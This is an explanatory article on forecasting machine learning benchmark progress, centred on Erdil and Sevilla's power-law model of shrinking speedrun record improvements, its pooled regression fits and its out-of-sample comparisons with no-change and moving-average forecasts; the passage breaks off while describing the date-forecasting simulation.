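# Forecasting machine learning benchmark progress with power laws

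## Benchmarks, records and the curves used to extend them

Benchmark forecasting uses the scores of earlier machine learning systems on a standard test to estimate what later systems will score. A common method is to fit a curve to past results and extend it, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. One candidate is the power law, under which each improvement tends to be smaller than the last, but the rate of shrinking slows over time. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) found this pattern in video game speedrunning world records and then tried it on machine learning.

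### Benchmarks and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark once a research community adopts them as its shared basis for comparison. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) keeps that definition and extends it to tests in which people interact with the system. The best-known benchmark in computer vision is probably ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million images that a system must sort into 1,000 classes (*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, 2022).

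Benchmarking took its modern form in the 1980s, in speech recognition and machine translation. Research groups trained their systems on the same public data and submitted them to a referee for scoring. Raji and colleagues report that researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. A steady series of small, comparable gains followed, and forecasts use these gains as data.

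On many benchmarks, the score is the share of tasks a system gets right. The error rate is the fraction it gets wrong, so a score of 92% means an error rate of 0.08.

A record, which machine learning papers call the state of the art, is the best score published on a benchmark so far. Suppose that four systems score 60%, 72%, 70% and 75%, in that order. The scores of 60%, 72% and 75% are records, with record numbers t = 1, 2 and 3 and error rates of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.25. The two improvements are therefore 0.12 and 0.03. Because t gives only the order of the records, the first improvement could have taken a week or two years.

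Records also depend partly on luck. If a system answers a share s of n tasks correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of chance variation) is about √(s(1−s)/n), which is 2 percentage points at 80% correct on 400 tasks. A system that beats the old record by one point may therefore be no better than the previous record holder.

### Why scores are hard to extend

The most obvious obstacle to extending a benchmark trend is that percentage scores cannot exceed 100%. If a score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, a straight line puts it at 100% a year later and at 120% the year after that. In practice, the ceiling is often lower than 100% and the floor is often higher than zero. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) note that wrong labels in the test data can put a perfect score out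 of reach even for the best possible system, and that random guessing earns 50% on a test with two equally common answers.

Many benchmarks get close enough to their ceilings for this to matter. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its leading systems are near the ceiling and chance alone could explain the differences between them. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks show saturation. However, they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated when its leading systems are tightly clustered well below 100%, and a new kind of system might still score clearly higher.

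Metrics are another difficulty. One benchmark may report points in a game and another the fraction of tasks solved, and a forecaster who wants to pool them needs a common scale. Ott and colleagues divide each improvement by the whole distance covered so far:

r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A)

Here R_i is the i-th record, A is the first result and M is the last. The formula describes past results well, but it doesn't help with forecasting, because M would have to be the end point that the forecaster is trying to find.

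Data are also scarce. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, but only 1,935 had results from three or more dates, the minimum needed to tell a curve from a straight line. According to Erdil and Sevilla, even the benchmarks that improve most often have only about 15 improvements.

The longer histories also vary in shape. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 of them, each with at least five entries over at least a year, into three clusters. In 460 cases the record rose fairly steadily. In 378 it came close to its highest value early and then flattened. In the remaining 241 it stayed flat for a long time before a late jump, which a smooth curve fitted during the flat stretch would have missed.

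Because records were scarce, Erdil and Sevilla started with speedrunning, which has far more of them than machine learning. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible under agreed rules. They submit their times to public leaderboards, chiefly on the website speedrun.com, where some games have had 50 or more successive world records.

### Log-odds

The usual remedy for the ceiling is to change the scale. Take the share of correct answers p, divide it by the share of wrong answers to get the odds, and take the natural logarithm:

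log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

A system that is right half the time has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The log-odds rise without limit as p approaches 1 and fall without limit as p approaches 0, so a straight line on this scale never reaches 100%.

Going from 50% to 67% correct roughly doubles the odds, from 1 to about 2, and raises the log-odds by about 0.7, from 0 to 0.7. Going from 0.5% to 1% correct also roughly doubles the odds, from 1/199 to 1/99, and raises the log-odds by about 0.7, from −5.3 to −4.6. The first gain is 34 times as large as the second in percentage points, but the two are about equal in log-odds. Going from 99% to 99.5% also adds about 0.7. The log-odds of the error rate change by the same amounts with the sign reversed.

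The two steps are equal because of the choice of scale, which doesn't show that they are equally hard. The scale also doesn't correct for bad labels. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that gets every task right will score 97%, or log-odds of about 3.5, but a curve in log-odds will continue past that point.

### Three curves

A linear curve, y = a + b·x, changes by the same amount at every step. An exponential curve, y = A·r^x, changes by the same proportion at every step; when r is between 0 and 1, the curve falls, which is called exponential decay. A power law, y = A·x^β, changes by the same proportion every time x doubles. An exponential curve becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law becomes one when both axes are.

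Suppose the first two improvements on an unbounded scale are 10 units and 8 units. Under the linear rule, each improvement is 2 units smaller than the last, and under the exponential rule, it is a fifth smaller. Under the power law, improvements shrink by a fifth each time the record number doubles, which corresponds to β ≈ −0.32. Rows 3 to 12 continue the series for ten steps.

| Record number t | Linear | Exponential | Power law |
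|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 7 | −2 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 8 | −4 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 9 | −6 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | −8 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 11 | −10 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 12 | −12 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The linear rule breaks down at the sixth improvement, because a record cannot get worse. Before that, it adds 12 units to the original 18. The exponential rule adds 28.6 units over the ten steps and can never add more than 32, however long the series runs. The power law adds 54.3 units over the same ten steps, and at this exponent its total has no upper limit.

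At the third improvement, though, the three rules give 6, 6.4 and 7.0, and ordinary scatter in real records would hide differences that small. Four or five records on a benchmark can be enough to show that improvements are shrinking but not which rule they follow, even though the exponential and power-law forecasts for the twelfth improvement differ by a factor of five.

### Three uses of the power law

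Forecasters of machine learning progress apply the power law y = A·x^β to three different pairs of quantities x and y.

Erdil and Sevilla use a power law with a negative exponent to relate the size of each improvement to its record number. The curve gives the likely size of the next improvement but not its date. Forecasting the record on a particular day also requires a model of the time between records.

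When a power law relates capability to calendar time, x is the time since some starting point and y measures what the best systems can do. The exponent is positive, and progress is speeding up if it is above 1. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) includes a power law of this kind as one of eight curves.

A power law can also relate error to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The exponent is negative, as it is when error is plotted against record number, but each point is a separate system, whether or not it set a record.

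These are different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppose that error halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, which is a power law, and that developers use ten times as much compute each year. Error then halves every two years, which is exponential decay over calendar time. If records also arrive at regular intervals, each improvement in the error rate is smaller than the last by a constant proportion, which is exponential decay in record number. Under these assumptions, a power law in compute is incompatible with a power law in record number.

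The choice of horizontal axis also affected forecasts of speedrunning records. In *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, Sevilla (2021) first extrapolated records by date and did no better than guessing that the record would stand. Using each record's position in the sequence instead gave a much closer fit, and its forecasts of the last record in each series beat that guess. Sevilla tentatively suggested that this was because the record number probably tracks the total number of attempts by players, which the date tracks poorly.

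### How to judge a forecast

A curve's close fit to the data used to produce it is weak evidence that its forecasts will be accurate. All three curves in the table fit the improvements of 10 and 8 units exactly, but the totals they forecast for the next ten steps range from 12 to 54. Forecasters therefore use out-of-sample tests, in which they hold back part of the data, fit the curve to the rest and compare its forecasts with the part they held back. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a textbook chapter, treats performance on new data as the only way to determine accuracy. For a sequence of records, it makes sense to hold back the latest ones, because a real forecaster also has to predict later records from earlier ones.

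Forecasts can also be tested against later results. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to measurements of AI capability by the research organisation METR and forecast that capability would level off. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a commentary on such forecasts, the next model released did not follow that path. One model is a small sample, but it tests the forecast on new data, which a good fit to old data does not.

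An average error also needs a baseline for comparison, since an error of 3% is impressive if the series often jumps by 20% but worthless if it hardly moves. The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value and so predicts that the present record will stand. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter in a forecasting book, cites a study of several businesses in which half of the forecasts did not improve on the no-change forecast. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers that compared simple with complex forecasting methods. In the 25 with quantitative comparisons, complexity raised the error by 27% on average. Yoon (1998), in *Forecasting with structural change*, showed that when the process behind a series changes, the no-change forecast can have a lower mean squared error than the true model.

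Records provide a more specific reason, which applies over short periods. Suppose a record falls in one week out of ten and each new record is 1% better than the old one. Over a single week, the no-change forecast is exactly right nine times in ten, and its average miss is 0.1%. A forecaster who knows the true average rate and predicts a 0.1% improvement every week will miss by 0.1% in nine weeks and by 0.9% in the tenth, so the better-informed forecast has a larger average miss, 0.18%. The choice of error measure can decide which forecast wins, because squaring each miss before averaging puts the better-informed forecast slightly ahead (0.09 against 0.10).

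Over a year, the same series would have about five new records, and the no-change forecast would be off by about 5%. Records never get worse, so this forecast can only underestimate progress, and its error grows with each new record. Beating it over a long period may show little more than that progress continued. A harder test is to compare the power law with other methods that also predict progress, such as an average of recent improvements or a simple trend.

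## The power-law model of shrinking speedrun improvements

The power-law model grew out of a failed attempt to extrapolate speedrun records by date. For *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, Sevilla collected 1,462 record runs set up to 30 July 2021, in 22 categories across 15 games. A category is a set of rules for completing a game, such as finishing by any route or collecting all 120 stars in Super Mario 64, and each category has its own series of records. In most series, improvements were large early and small later. In some, a burst of faster progress interrupted the slowdown, presumably because a player had found a new trick or route.

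After simple linear extrapolation failed, Sevilla tried extrapolating each record relative to the first run in its category, but that failed too. Adding regularly spaced observations for the periods without a new record made these forecasts worse. The best version used only the last eight weeks of data in each category, and it still did worse than predicting no change in the record.

A reader of the study plotted the records by their position in the sequence, on a logarithmic scale, and the curves for different games fell fairly close together. When Sevilla redrew the plot with dates, the pattern was much weaker. These plots led to the regression on record number, which did beat the no-change forecast. The test was small, covering only the last record in each of the 22 categories.

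### Record number as a measure of effort

A game can go months with few serious attempts and then attract many new players. This would explain why the number of records set so far tracks effort better than the date does, but nobody has a full count of attempts to check this against.

In the simplest case, every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution of times. The best of n attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n. Adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of records after n attempts of approximately ln n + 0.577 (Wergen, 2012, *Records in stochastic processes*). A hundred attempts should produce about 5 records, and ten thousand about 10. Each additional record requires roughly 2.7 times as many total attempts, so record number is a logarithmic measure of effort.

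Real speedrunning produces far more records than the formula predicts. According to Guinness World Records' *Most speedrun videogame*, players had made 49,013 runs of Super Mario 64 by June 2025, more than of any other game. Even if all of them had been in one category, the formula would give only about 11 records. Some categories have 50 or more records, and under the formula, reaching 50 would take about 3 × 10²¹ equal attempts. The official count omits many attempts because many runners submit only their personal bests, but no plausible correction would bring it near that number.

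The timing of records also doesn't fit a model in which attempts are independent and all have the same odds. If players made such attempts at a constant rate, the wait for each new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the last one. Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits were roughly constant or grew slowly. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) compared 171 series of records from sports, games, biology and technology with several simple models, and the same-odds model reproduced almost none of them. Speedrunners practise, copy each other's routes and find new tricks, so later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones.

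Record number therefore probably rises with effort, but nobody knows how fast, and the rate may differ between games. Berdahl and colleagues also found in their study of marathon running that records alone can hide much of the process behind them. A list of records leaves out failed attempts, so it cannot show whether a small improvement took ten tries or ten thousand.

A model based on record number can therefore forecast how much players will beat the record by if they do beat it, but not how much improvement another thousand attempts would bring.

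### The 2023 data

For their 2023 paper, Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records as of 14 October 2022. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records, about 69 per category. They repeated the analysis with 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games, and the results didn't change significantly.

Erdil and Sevilla treat each set of rules for a game as a separate series, so the 25 categories cover fewer than 25 games. Super Mario Odyssey alone supplies at least three. A trick that saves time in one category of a game may also save time in another, so the data probably contain less independent information than data from 25 different games would.

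The minimum of 50 records also leaves out games whose players lost interest after 10 or 20. The model describes categories that kept attracting successful attempts, and someone forecasting a new game cannot know whether it will be one of them.

Erdil and Sevilla took the logarithm of each improvement and averaged the results across the 25 categories at each record number. The averages fell close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the record number, as expected under a power law. The spread between categories also stayed roughly the same along the line, so a single regression with constant scatter seemed reasonable.

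### The model equation

For category c, the model is:

log log(R_t / R_(t+1)) = α_c + β_c · log t + ε

Here R_t is the time of record number t, R_(t+1) is the time of the next record, and all logarithms are natural. The left side measures the size of the improvement.

If a record falls from 1,000 seconds to 900, the ratio of the old time to the new one is 1.11. This ratio puts short and long games on the same scale, which matters because the records in this dataset range from less than an hour for some categories of Celeste to several hours for one category of Super Mario Odyssey.

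The first logarithm turns 1.11 into 0.105, which is close to the proportional improvement of 10%. The two are almost identical for smaller improvements. For example, a fall from 1,000 seconds to 990 is a 1% improvement and gives 0.01005. The logarithms for successive records also add up to the logarithm for the total improvement.

The second logarithm turns 0.105 into −2.25 and 0.01005 into −4.60. Its purpose is to make a power law into a straight line. Undoing it gives:

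log(R_t / R_(t+1)) = A · t^β_c · e^ε, where A = e^α_c

This is the power law y = A·x^β with record number on the horizontal axis and an extra factor for random variation. Unlike a straight line through record times, the model cannot forecast a new record slower than the old one, because the right side is always positive, or a time below zero, because it multiplies the present record by a number between 0 and 1.

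The coefficient α_c sets the typical size of the first improvement, because log t is zero when t = 1. The coefficient β_c sets how quickly improvements shrink. Doubling the record number multiplies the typical improvement by 2^β_c, so the improvement halves if β_c is −1.

The error term ε covers everything else, including luck, new tricks and the arrival of an exceptional player. The model assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance in every category. Because the errors are on a double-logarithmic scale, they multiply the improvement instead of adding to it. An error of +0.7 roughly doubles the improvement, and an equally likely error of −0.7 roughly halves it.

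Improvement sizes therefore follow a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are very large. The large ones pull the mean above the median, so a forecaster has to specify which one they are predicting.

### A forecast from the first ten records

Erdil and Sevilla began by fitting the model to the first ten records in each category. Ten records contain nine improvements, so the fit used 225 observations. It gave an average α of −2.029, an average β of −1.297 and a residual variance of 0.796.

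For a category with these average coefficients, the median first improvement is:

- log(R_1 / R_2) = e^(−2.029) = 0.131
- R_2 / R_1 = e^(−0.131) = 0.877

The record falls by about 12%, so a first record of 1,000 seconds drops to about 877.

At t = 10 the calculation is:

- α + β · log 10 = −2.029 − 1.297 × 2.303 = −5.015
- log(R_10 / R_11) = e^(−5.015) = 0.0066
- R_11 / R_10 = e^(−0.0066) = 0.993

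The median improvement is now about 0.7%. If the tenth record is 1,000 seconds, the median forecast for the eleventh is about 993 seconds. The eleventh record is also the first improvement outside the data used for the fit.

The range around that forecast is wide. A residual variance of 0.796 means a standard deviation of 0.89, so about 95% of improvements should be within a factor of 5.7 of the median in either direction. For the same 1,000-second record, the next record should be between about 963 and 999 seconds. The actual uncertainty is larger because this range assumes that the category's coefficients match the average.

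The mean improvement is about 1.5 times the median because occasional large improvements raise the mean. In a forecast covering many records, adding up median improvements would therefore underestimate total progress.

### How the model pools categories

Nine improvements are too few to estimate a slope reliably. With as much scatter as in the ten-record fit, a regression on a single category would have a standard error of about 0.44 for β. If the true slope were −1.3, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −2.2 and −0.4, which correspond to improvements shrinking by 78% and 26% respectively each time the record number doubles.

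A random effects model reduces this problem by using information from every category. It assumes that each category has its own α and β, drawn from normal distributions shared by all categories. The fit estimates the mean and variance of those distributions and the scatter of individual improvements around each category's line.

The model then combines each category's own data with the overall average. For the slope alone, the calculation is approximately:

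pooled slope = w · own slope + (1 − w) · average slope

w = V / (V + S²)

V is the variance of the true slopes across categories, and S is the standard error of the slope estimated from one category alone. The weight w on a category's own data is large if categories differ a lot, or if the category has enough records for a precise estimate. The full model estimates α and β together, so its weights differ slightly.

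In the ten-record fit, V is 0.112 and S² is about 0.19, so a category's own slope gets a weight of about 0.37. If a category's nine improvements give an estimated slope of −0.5, meaning that they are hardly shrinking, the pooled estimate is 0.37 × (−0.5) + 0.63 × (−1.297), or about −1.0. This is closer to the average slope of −1.297 because most of the difference from the average is attributed to chance.

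With less data, the slope is pulled more strongly toward the average. A category with only three records has two improvements, so its own slope would get a weight of about 0.03 and its forecast would use almost exactly the average slope. This is sensible because two noisy points give very little information about a curve.

Fitting a separate regression for each category is the same calculation with w set to 1. Erdil and Sevilla call this the fixed effects model. It lets an unusual game keep its unusual slope, whereas pooling moves that slope towards the average even when the difference is real. In their comparison with the pooled model, the separate regressions also had more recent data, since they used every record up to the one being forecast, while the pooled model used only the first ten in each category. The pooled model still had a slightly lower average error.

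The right amount of pooling is uncertain, though. The standard error of V is 0.054, about half of V. Raising V by one standard error increases the weight on a category's own slope from 0.37 to 0.46, and lowering V by one standard error reduces the weight to 0.23. Twenty-five categories are enough to estimate an average slope, but they give only a rough idea of how much slopes differ.

Pooling also assumes that the categories are similar enough to share a distribution. This assumption is easier to defend for popular speedruns, which all measure completion time under public rules, than for a mixture of unrelated contests.

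### Alternatives and trend breaks

Erdil and Sevilla tried several more complicated models before choosing this one. Most were hidden Markov models, which assume that a series moves between states an observer cannot see directly. A speedrun might, for example, alternate between slow refinement and rapid discovery, and the model would estimate the current state from recent records.

When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the hidden Markov models properly, the models tended to become deterministic, with no random movement between states. The forecasts also depended heavily on the exact rule they assumed for how the hidden state changes. A simple regression did as well or better, so Erdil and Sevilla dropped the hidden Markov models.

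The regression cannot represent a trend break, in which slow progress suddenly gives way to a faster phase. Sevilla had already seen such phases in the 2021 data. Erdil and Sevilla also saw clear breaks in the 2023 data but left them for later work, because only a few of the 25 series had a break and none appeared to have more than one. These were too few examples to test a model of when breaks occur.

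The omission can also make the model underestimate progress after a jump, when a game is changing fastest. Suppose that a player finds a shortcut at record 30. In the model, the resulting improvement can be a large random error, but the error at record 31 is independent of it. Other players will spend the following weeks learning and refining the shortcut, so the next several improvements are likely to be larger than the forecast.

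### What changes with fifty records

Erdil and Sevilla also fitted the model to the first 50 records in each category, which gave them 1,225 improvements. The average α was −2.484 and the average β was −0.934. With these values, the typical improvement falls by 48% when the record number doubles, compared with 59% in the ten-record fit.

The table shows the median improvement under each fit for a record that currently stands at 1,000 seconds.

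| Record number t | Ten-record fit | Fifty-record fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 2 | 52 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5 | 16 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 10 | 6.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| 20 | 2.7 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| 50 | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

The ten-record fit predicts larger improvements than the fifty-record fit up to t = 3 and smaller ones after that. At t = 50, the fifty-record fit's prediction is about 2.6 times as large.

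These differences build up over a long forecast. Suppose the tenth record is 1,000 seconds and each of the next forty improvements is at the median. The ten-record fit predicts a fiftieth record of about 916 seconds, and the fifty-record fit predicts about 845. The total improvement is nearly twice as large under the fifty-record fit, even though both fits use the same equation and games.

Random estimation error is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals for the average slope don't overlap, running from −1.514 to −1.081 in the ten-record fit and from −1.011 to −0.858 in the fifty-record fit. The averages also fall on opposite sides of −1, the threshold that determines whether record times level off above zero or keep falling towards it.

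One possible reason is that the earliest records are unreliable. Sevilla warned about this in the discussion of *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, because the first time on a category's leaderboard basically reflects whoever first thought to submit a run. If that time is slow, the next few improvements will be large and the initial decline will look steep. The first improvement also strongly influences a short fit. In a fit to nine improvements, it accounts for almost half of the variation in log t that determines the slope, compared with less than a quarter in a fit to 49.

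Trend breaks could have a similar effect. A discovery at record 30 adds large improvements late in the series, which makes the overall decline look gentler but does not affect a fit to the first ten records. The decline may also deviate from an exact power law, slowing gradually as records accumulate. The two sets of coefficients are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The fifty-record fit also has more scatter. The residual variance rises from 0.796 to 1.140, either because later improvements are less regular or because one straight line describes fifty records less well than ten. About 95% of improvements should now be within a factor of 8 of the median. For a 1,000-second record at t = 50, that range is roughly 0.3 to 17 seconds, which easily includes the 0.8 seconds that the ten-record fit predicts. A forecaster would therefore have to compare the two fits over many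 new records to tell which is better.

Over the longer window, the variance of the categories' slopes also drops from 0.112 to 0.008, while the variance of α rises from 0.075 to 0.256. Categories therefore differ mainly in the overall size of their improvements and hardly at all in how quickly those improvements shrink. Because the slopes vary so little, each category's estimated slope is pulled strongly towards the average, and its own slope gets a weight of only about 0.2 even with 49 improvements per category.

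For a new speedrun with ten records, a forecaster could use the average slope from the much longer histories of older games, rather than from only their opening records. Machine learning benchmarks don't have such long histories.

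## Speedrun forecasts against simple baselines

Erdil and Sevilla tested the pooled model by fitting it to the first ten records in each category and then forecasting every later improvement. The fit used 225 of the 1,706 improvements across the 25 categories, which left 1,481 to forecast, or about 59 per category. The coefficients stayed fixed, so the forecast for a category's sixtieth record relied on the same data as the forecast for its eleventh.

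Every case in the test is an actual improvement, so the no-change forecast is wrong all 1,481 times.

### The rival forecasts

Erdil and Sevilla compared the pooled model with three alternatives. The first was the no-change forecast, whose average miss is simply the average improvement.

The second was the set of separate regressions, one per category, which could use every record up to the one being forecast.

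The third was an exponential moving average, which forecasts the next improvement from a weighted average of past ones. After each new record, the forecast moves part of the way towards the latest improvement:

new forecast = old forecast + a · (latest improvement − old forecast)

If a is 0.3 and the record falls by 1% after a forecast of 2%, the next forecast is 1.7%. A higher value of a gives more weight to recent improvements. The moving average does not assume a power law, but unlike the no-change forecast, it predicts progress.

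It also had an unfair advantage because Erdil and Sevilla used the single value of a that turned out to work best across all categories, which a real forecaster could not have known.

| Forecast | Data available | L2 error | L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | Present record | 3.332% | 0.768% |
| Pooled model | First ten records in all 25 categories | 3.203% | 0.591% |
| Separate regressions | All earlier records in the same category | 3.221% | 0.615% |
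| Best moving average | All earlier records in the same category, with a chosen afterwards | 3.319% | 0.678% |

The pooled model has the lowest error on both measures, despite using the oldest data. For a record of 1,000 seconds, its forecasts are off by 5.9 seconds on average, compared with 6.8 for the moving average and 7.7 for the no-change forecast.

The pooled model had a small advantage because it was fitted to the opening records of every category, whatever their dates. A category that opened in 2020 could therefore influence the forecast of a record set in 2015. The test is out-of-sample, but the model could use data that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

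### Why the two error measures differ

Compared with the no-change forecast, the pooled model cuts L1 error by 23% but L2 error by only 4%. The L2 reduction is smaller because of a few very large improvements.

Suppose a record falls ten times, nine times by 0.5% and once by 10%. The no-change forecast has an L1 error of 1.45% and an L2 error (here and in the table, the square root of the average squared miss) of 3.20%. A forecaster who predicts 0.4% every time misses the nine small improvements by 0.1 percentage points each and the large one by 9.6. The L1 error falls by 28%, to 1.05%, but the L2 error falls by only 5%, to 3.04%, because nearly all of the L2 error comes from the large improvement.

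*Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, gives the general relation that squared L2 error equals squared L1 error plus the variance of the absolute misses. For the no-change forecast on speedruns, squared L1 error makes up about 5% of the total, and the variance makes up the rest.

Most of the large jumps came fairly early. When Erdil and Sevilla started the test after the twentieth record instead of the tenth, the L2 error of the no-change forecast fell from 3.332% to 1.346%. These figures imply that the 250 improvements between the tenth and twentieth records account for about 86% of that method's squared error but only 17% of its forecasts. None of the four methods predicted the largest jumps well.

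Which measure should get more weight depends on the purpose of the forecast. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither is inherently better, since each is optimal for a different distribution of errors. L2 suits normally distributed errors, but the errors in the pooled model are normal only after taking the logarithm of each improvement. Scoring the forecasts on that scale would be a natural choice, but the no-change forecast would then have an infinite error, because it predicts zero improvement and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

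The 23% cut is more relevant to the size of a typical improvement, and the 4% figure to the possibility of sudden leaps.

### How strong the evidence is

The pooled model's 4% lead over the no-change forecast in L2 error was significant at about p = 10⁻⁵, meaning that a lead this large would be extremely unlikely if the methods were equally good. Erdil and Sevilla tested this with a bootstrap because a few jumps affect the error so much that a 4% difference could easily be luck. They repeatedly drew random samples from the 1,481 forecasts, allowing repeats, and compared the two methods' errors on each sample.

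Such a small difference can be significant because both methods forecast the same improvements and tend to have large errors on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this effect for two language models that answer the same questions. The variance of the difference between their average scores is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so whatever makes a question hard for both models largely cancels out.

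Suppose two forecasting methods each have an average error with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If their errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.71 points, so a gap of 0.13 points is too small to distinguish from chance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.07 points, and the same gap is nearly two standard errors.

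According to Erdil and Sevilla, the pooled model beats the no-change forecast in almost every case. This test is easy to pass, because any predicted improvement greater than zero and less than twice the actual improvement beats the no-change forecast. For example, a prediction that a 1,000-second record will fall by one second does better than no change whenever the record falls by more than half a second. Forecasts that underestimate the improvement therefore often beat the no-change forecast, though by small margins, and the ten-record fit does seem to underestimate improvements at later records.

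The comparison with the moving average is more informative, but it gives only weak evidence for the pooled model. The pooled model's L2 error is 3.5% lower than the moving average's, almost as large a reduction as against the no-change forecast, but the p-value is 0.15. This is probably because the moving average reacts to jumps. If its forecast is 1%, a is 0.1 and the record falls by 30%, the next forecast rises to 3.9%. That can make the forecast better or worse, depending on whether more large improvements follow, so the gap between the pooled model and the moving average varies much more from one forecast to the next than the gap between the pooled model and the no-change forecast.

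Even the p-value of 10⁻⁵ is probably too small. Erdil and Sevilla don't raise this objection, but it follows from their description of the bootstrap. It draws forecasts one at a time, which treats all 1,481 as independent, but the 59 or so forecasts in a category all depend on the same two coefficients. If the first ten records give a category too steep a slope, nearly all of its later forecasts will be too low. Forecast errors can also be related because a new trick can affect several improvements in a row.

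The standard remedy is to resample whole groups. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), an econometrics paper, resamples entire units, such as US states, to preserve the dependence between observations of the same unit over time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes the same method for related test questions. For speedruns, this would mean drawing 25 categories at a time, or preferably whole games, since a trick can carry over from one category to another.

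The correction can be large. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. If the standard error also tripled here, a one-sided p-value of 10⁻⁵ would become about 0.08. Nobody knows the right factor for speedruns, but the pooled model's lead over the no-change forecast is consistent enough to suggest that it would remain significant in most categories. Its lead over the moving average isn't significant even without the correction.

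### From three records to thirty

Erdil and Sevilla repeated the test with different cutoffs, fitting the pooled model to the first 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 records in each category. The table gives the L2 errors. Each column covers a different set of later improvements, so errors are comparable only within a column.

| Forecast | 3 records | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
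| No-change | 3.546% | 3.314% | 3.332% | 1.346% | 1.357% |
| Pooled model | 3.285% | 3.163% | 3.203% | 1.224% | 1.272% |
| Separate regressions | 3.538% | 3.173% | 3.221% | 1.225% | 1.252% |
| Best moving average | 3.790% | 3.447% | 3.319% | 1.268% | 1.281% |

Pooling helps most when the series are short. With a cutoff of three records, the pooled model's error is 7% lower than that of the no-change forecast, while the separate regressions hardly improve on that forecast.

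A line through two improvements fits them perfectly, even if they were mostly luck. If a record falls by 2% and then by 6%, a separate regression extrapolates that growth and forecasts an improvement of about 11% next, whereas the pooled model would forecast an improvement smaller than 6%.

Subtracting the squared errors in the table's second column from those in the first isolates these early forecasts, the 50 made after the third and fourth records. This works because a separate regression for a given record uses the same data whatever the cutoff. The separate regressions are less accurate than the no-change forecast on these 50, with an L2 error of about 9.5% compared with 8.0%, but more accurate on later ones.

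The moving average does even worse on short series. It does worse than the no-change forecast at cutoffs of three and five records, even with the best value of a. It is slightly better at a cutoff of 10 and about 6% better at 20 and 30.

This is roughly what a power law would produce. *Exponential Smoothing*, a textbook chapter, describes the method as a compromise between the average of all past values, which is stable but may be out of date, and the latest value, which is current but noisy. That compromise works poorly early in a series. With the average slope from the fifty-record fit, the typical improvement falls by 48% between records 3 and 6, so even a short average is badly out of date. Between records 30 and 33 it falls by only about 9%, so the moving average can smooth out luck over many records without lagging far behind.

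At 20 records, the pooled model and the separate regressions are practically tied, and at 30 the separate regressions lead by 0.02 percentage points. Erdil and Sevilla attribute the change to the longer histories, which allow more precise estimates for each category. That is probably part of the reason, but the separate regressions are also updated with new records, whereas the pooled model uses only records up to the cutoff. If Erdil and Sevilla had refitted the pooled model after every record, it might still have been ahead at 30. The results at three and five records are better evidence for pooling, because the pooled model won there even though its data was less recent.

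### From improvement sizes to dates

None of these tests forecasts what the record will be on a particular day. That was the problem Sevilla had left open in *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*. To solve it, Erdil and Sevilla added a second regression for the time between records:

log(T_(t+1) − T_t) = ζ_c + γ_c · t + ε

Here T_t is the date of record number t in category c, so the left side is the logarithm of the wait for the next record. ζ_c sets the general length of the waits, and ε is random variation. Each new record multiplies the typical wait by e^γ_c. If γ_c is 0.05, the typical wait grows by about 5% with each record and doubles after about 14 records.

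A negative γ_c is a problem because the regression, taken literally, then forecasts infinitely many records in a finite time. If the typical wait is now ten days and γ_c is −0.05, for example, each wait is about 5% shorter than the last, and infinitely many waits add up to only 205 days.

Erdil and Sevilla therefore used the regression only when its estimate of γ_c was positive. Otherwise, they drew waits at random from the category's past waits, which assumes that records will keep arriving at about their past rate. They call this a crude way to express their belief that waits shouldn't shrink exponentially, and say it works well in practice.

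A forecast combines the two regressions in a simulation:

1. Draw a random wait for the next record.
2. If the wait ends before the forecast date, draw the size of the improvement from the category's power-law regression and lower the record.
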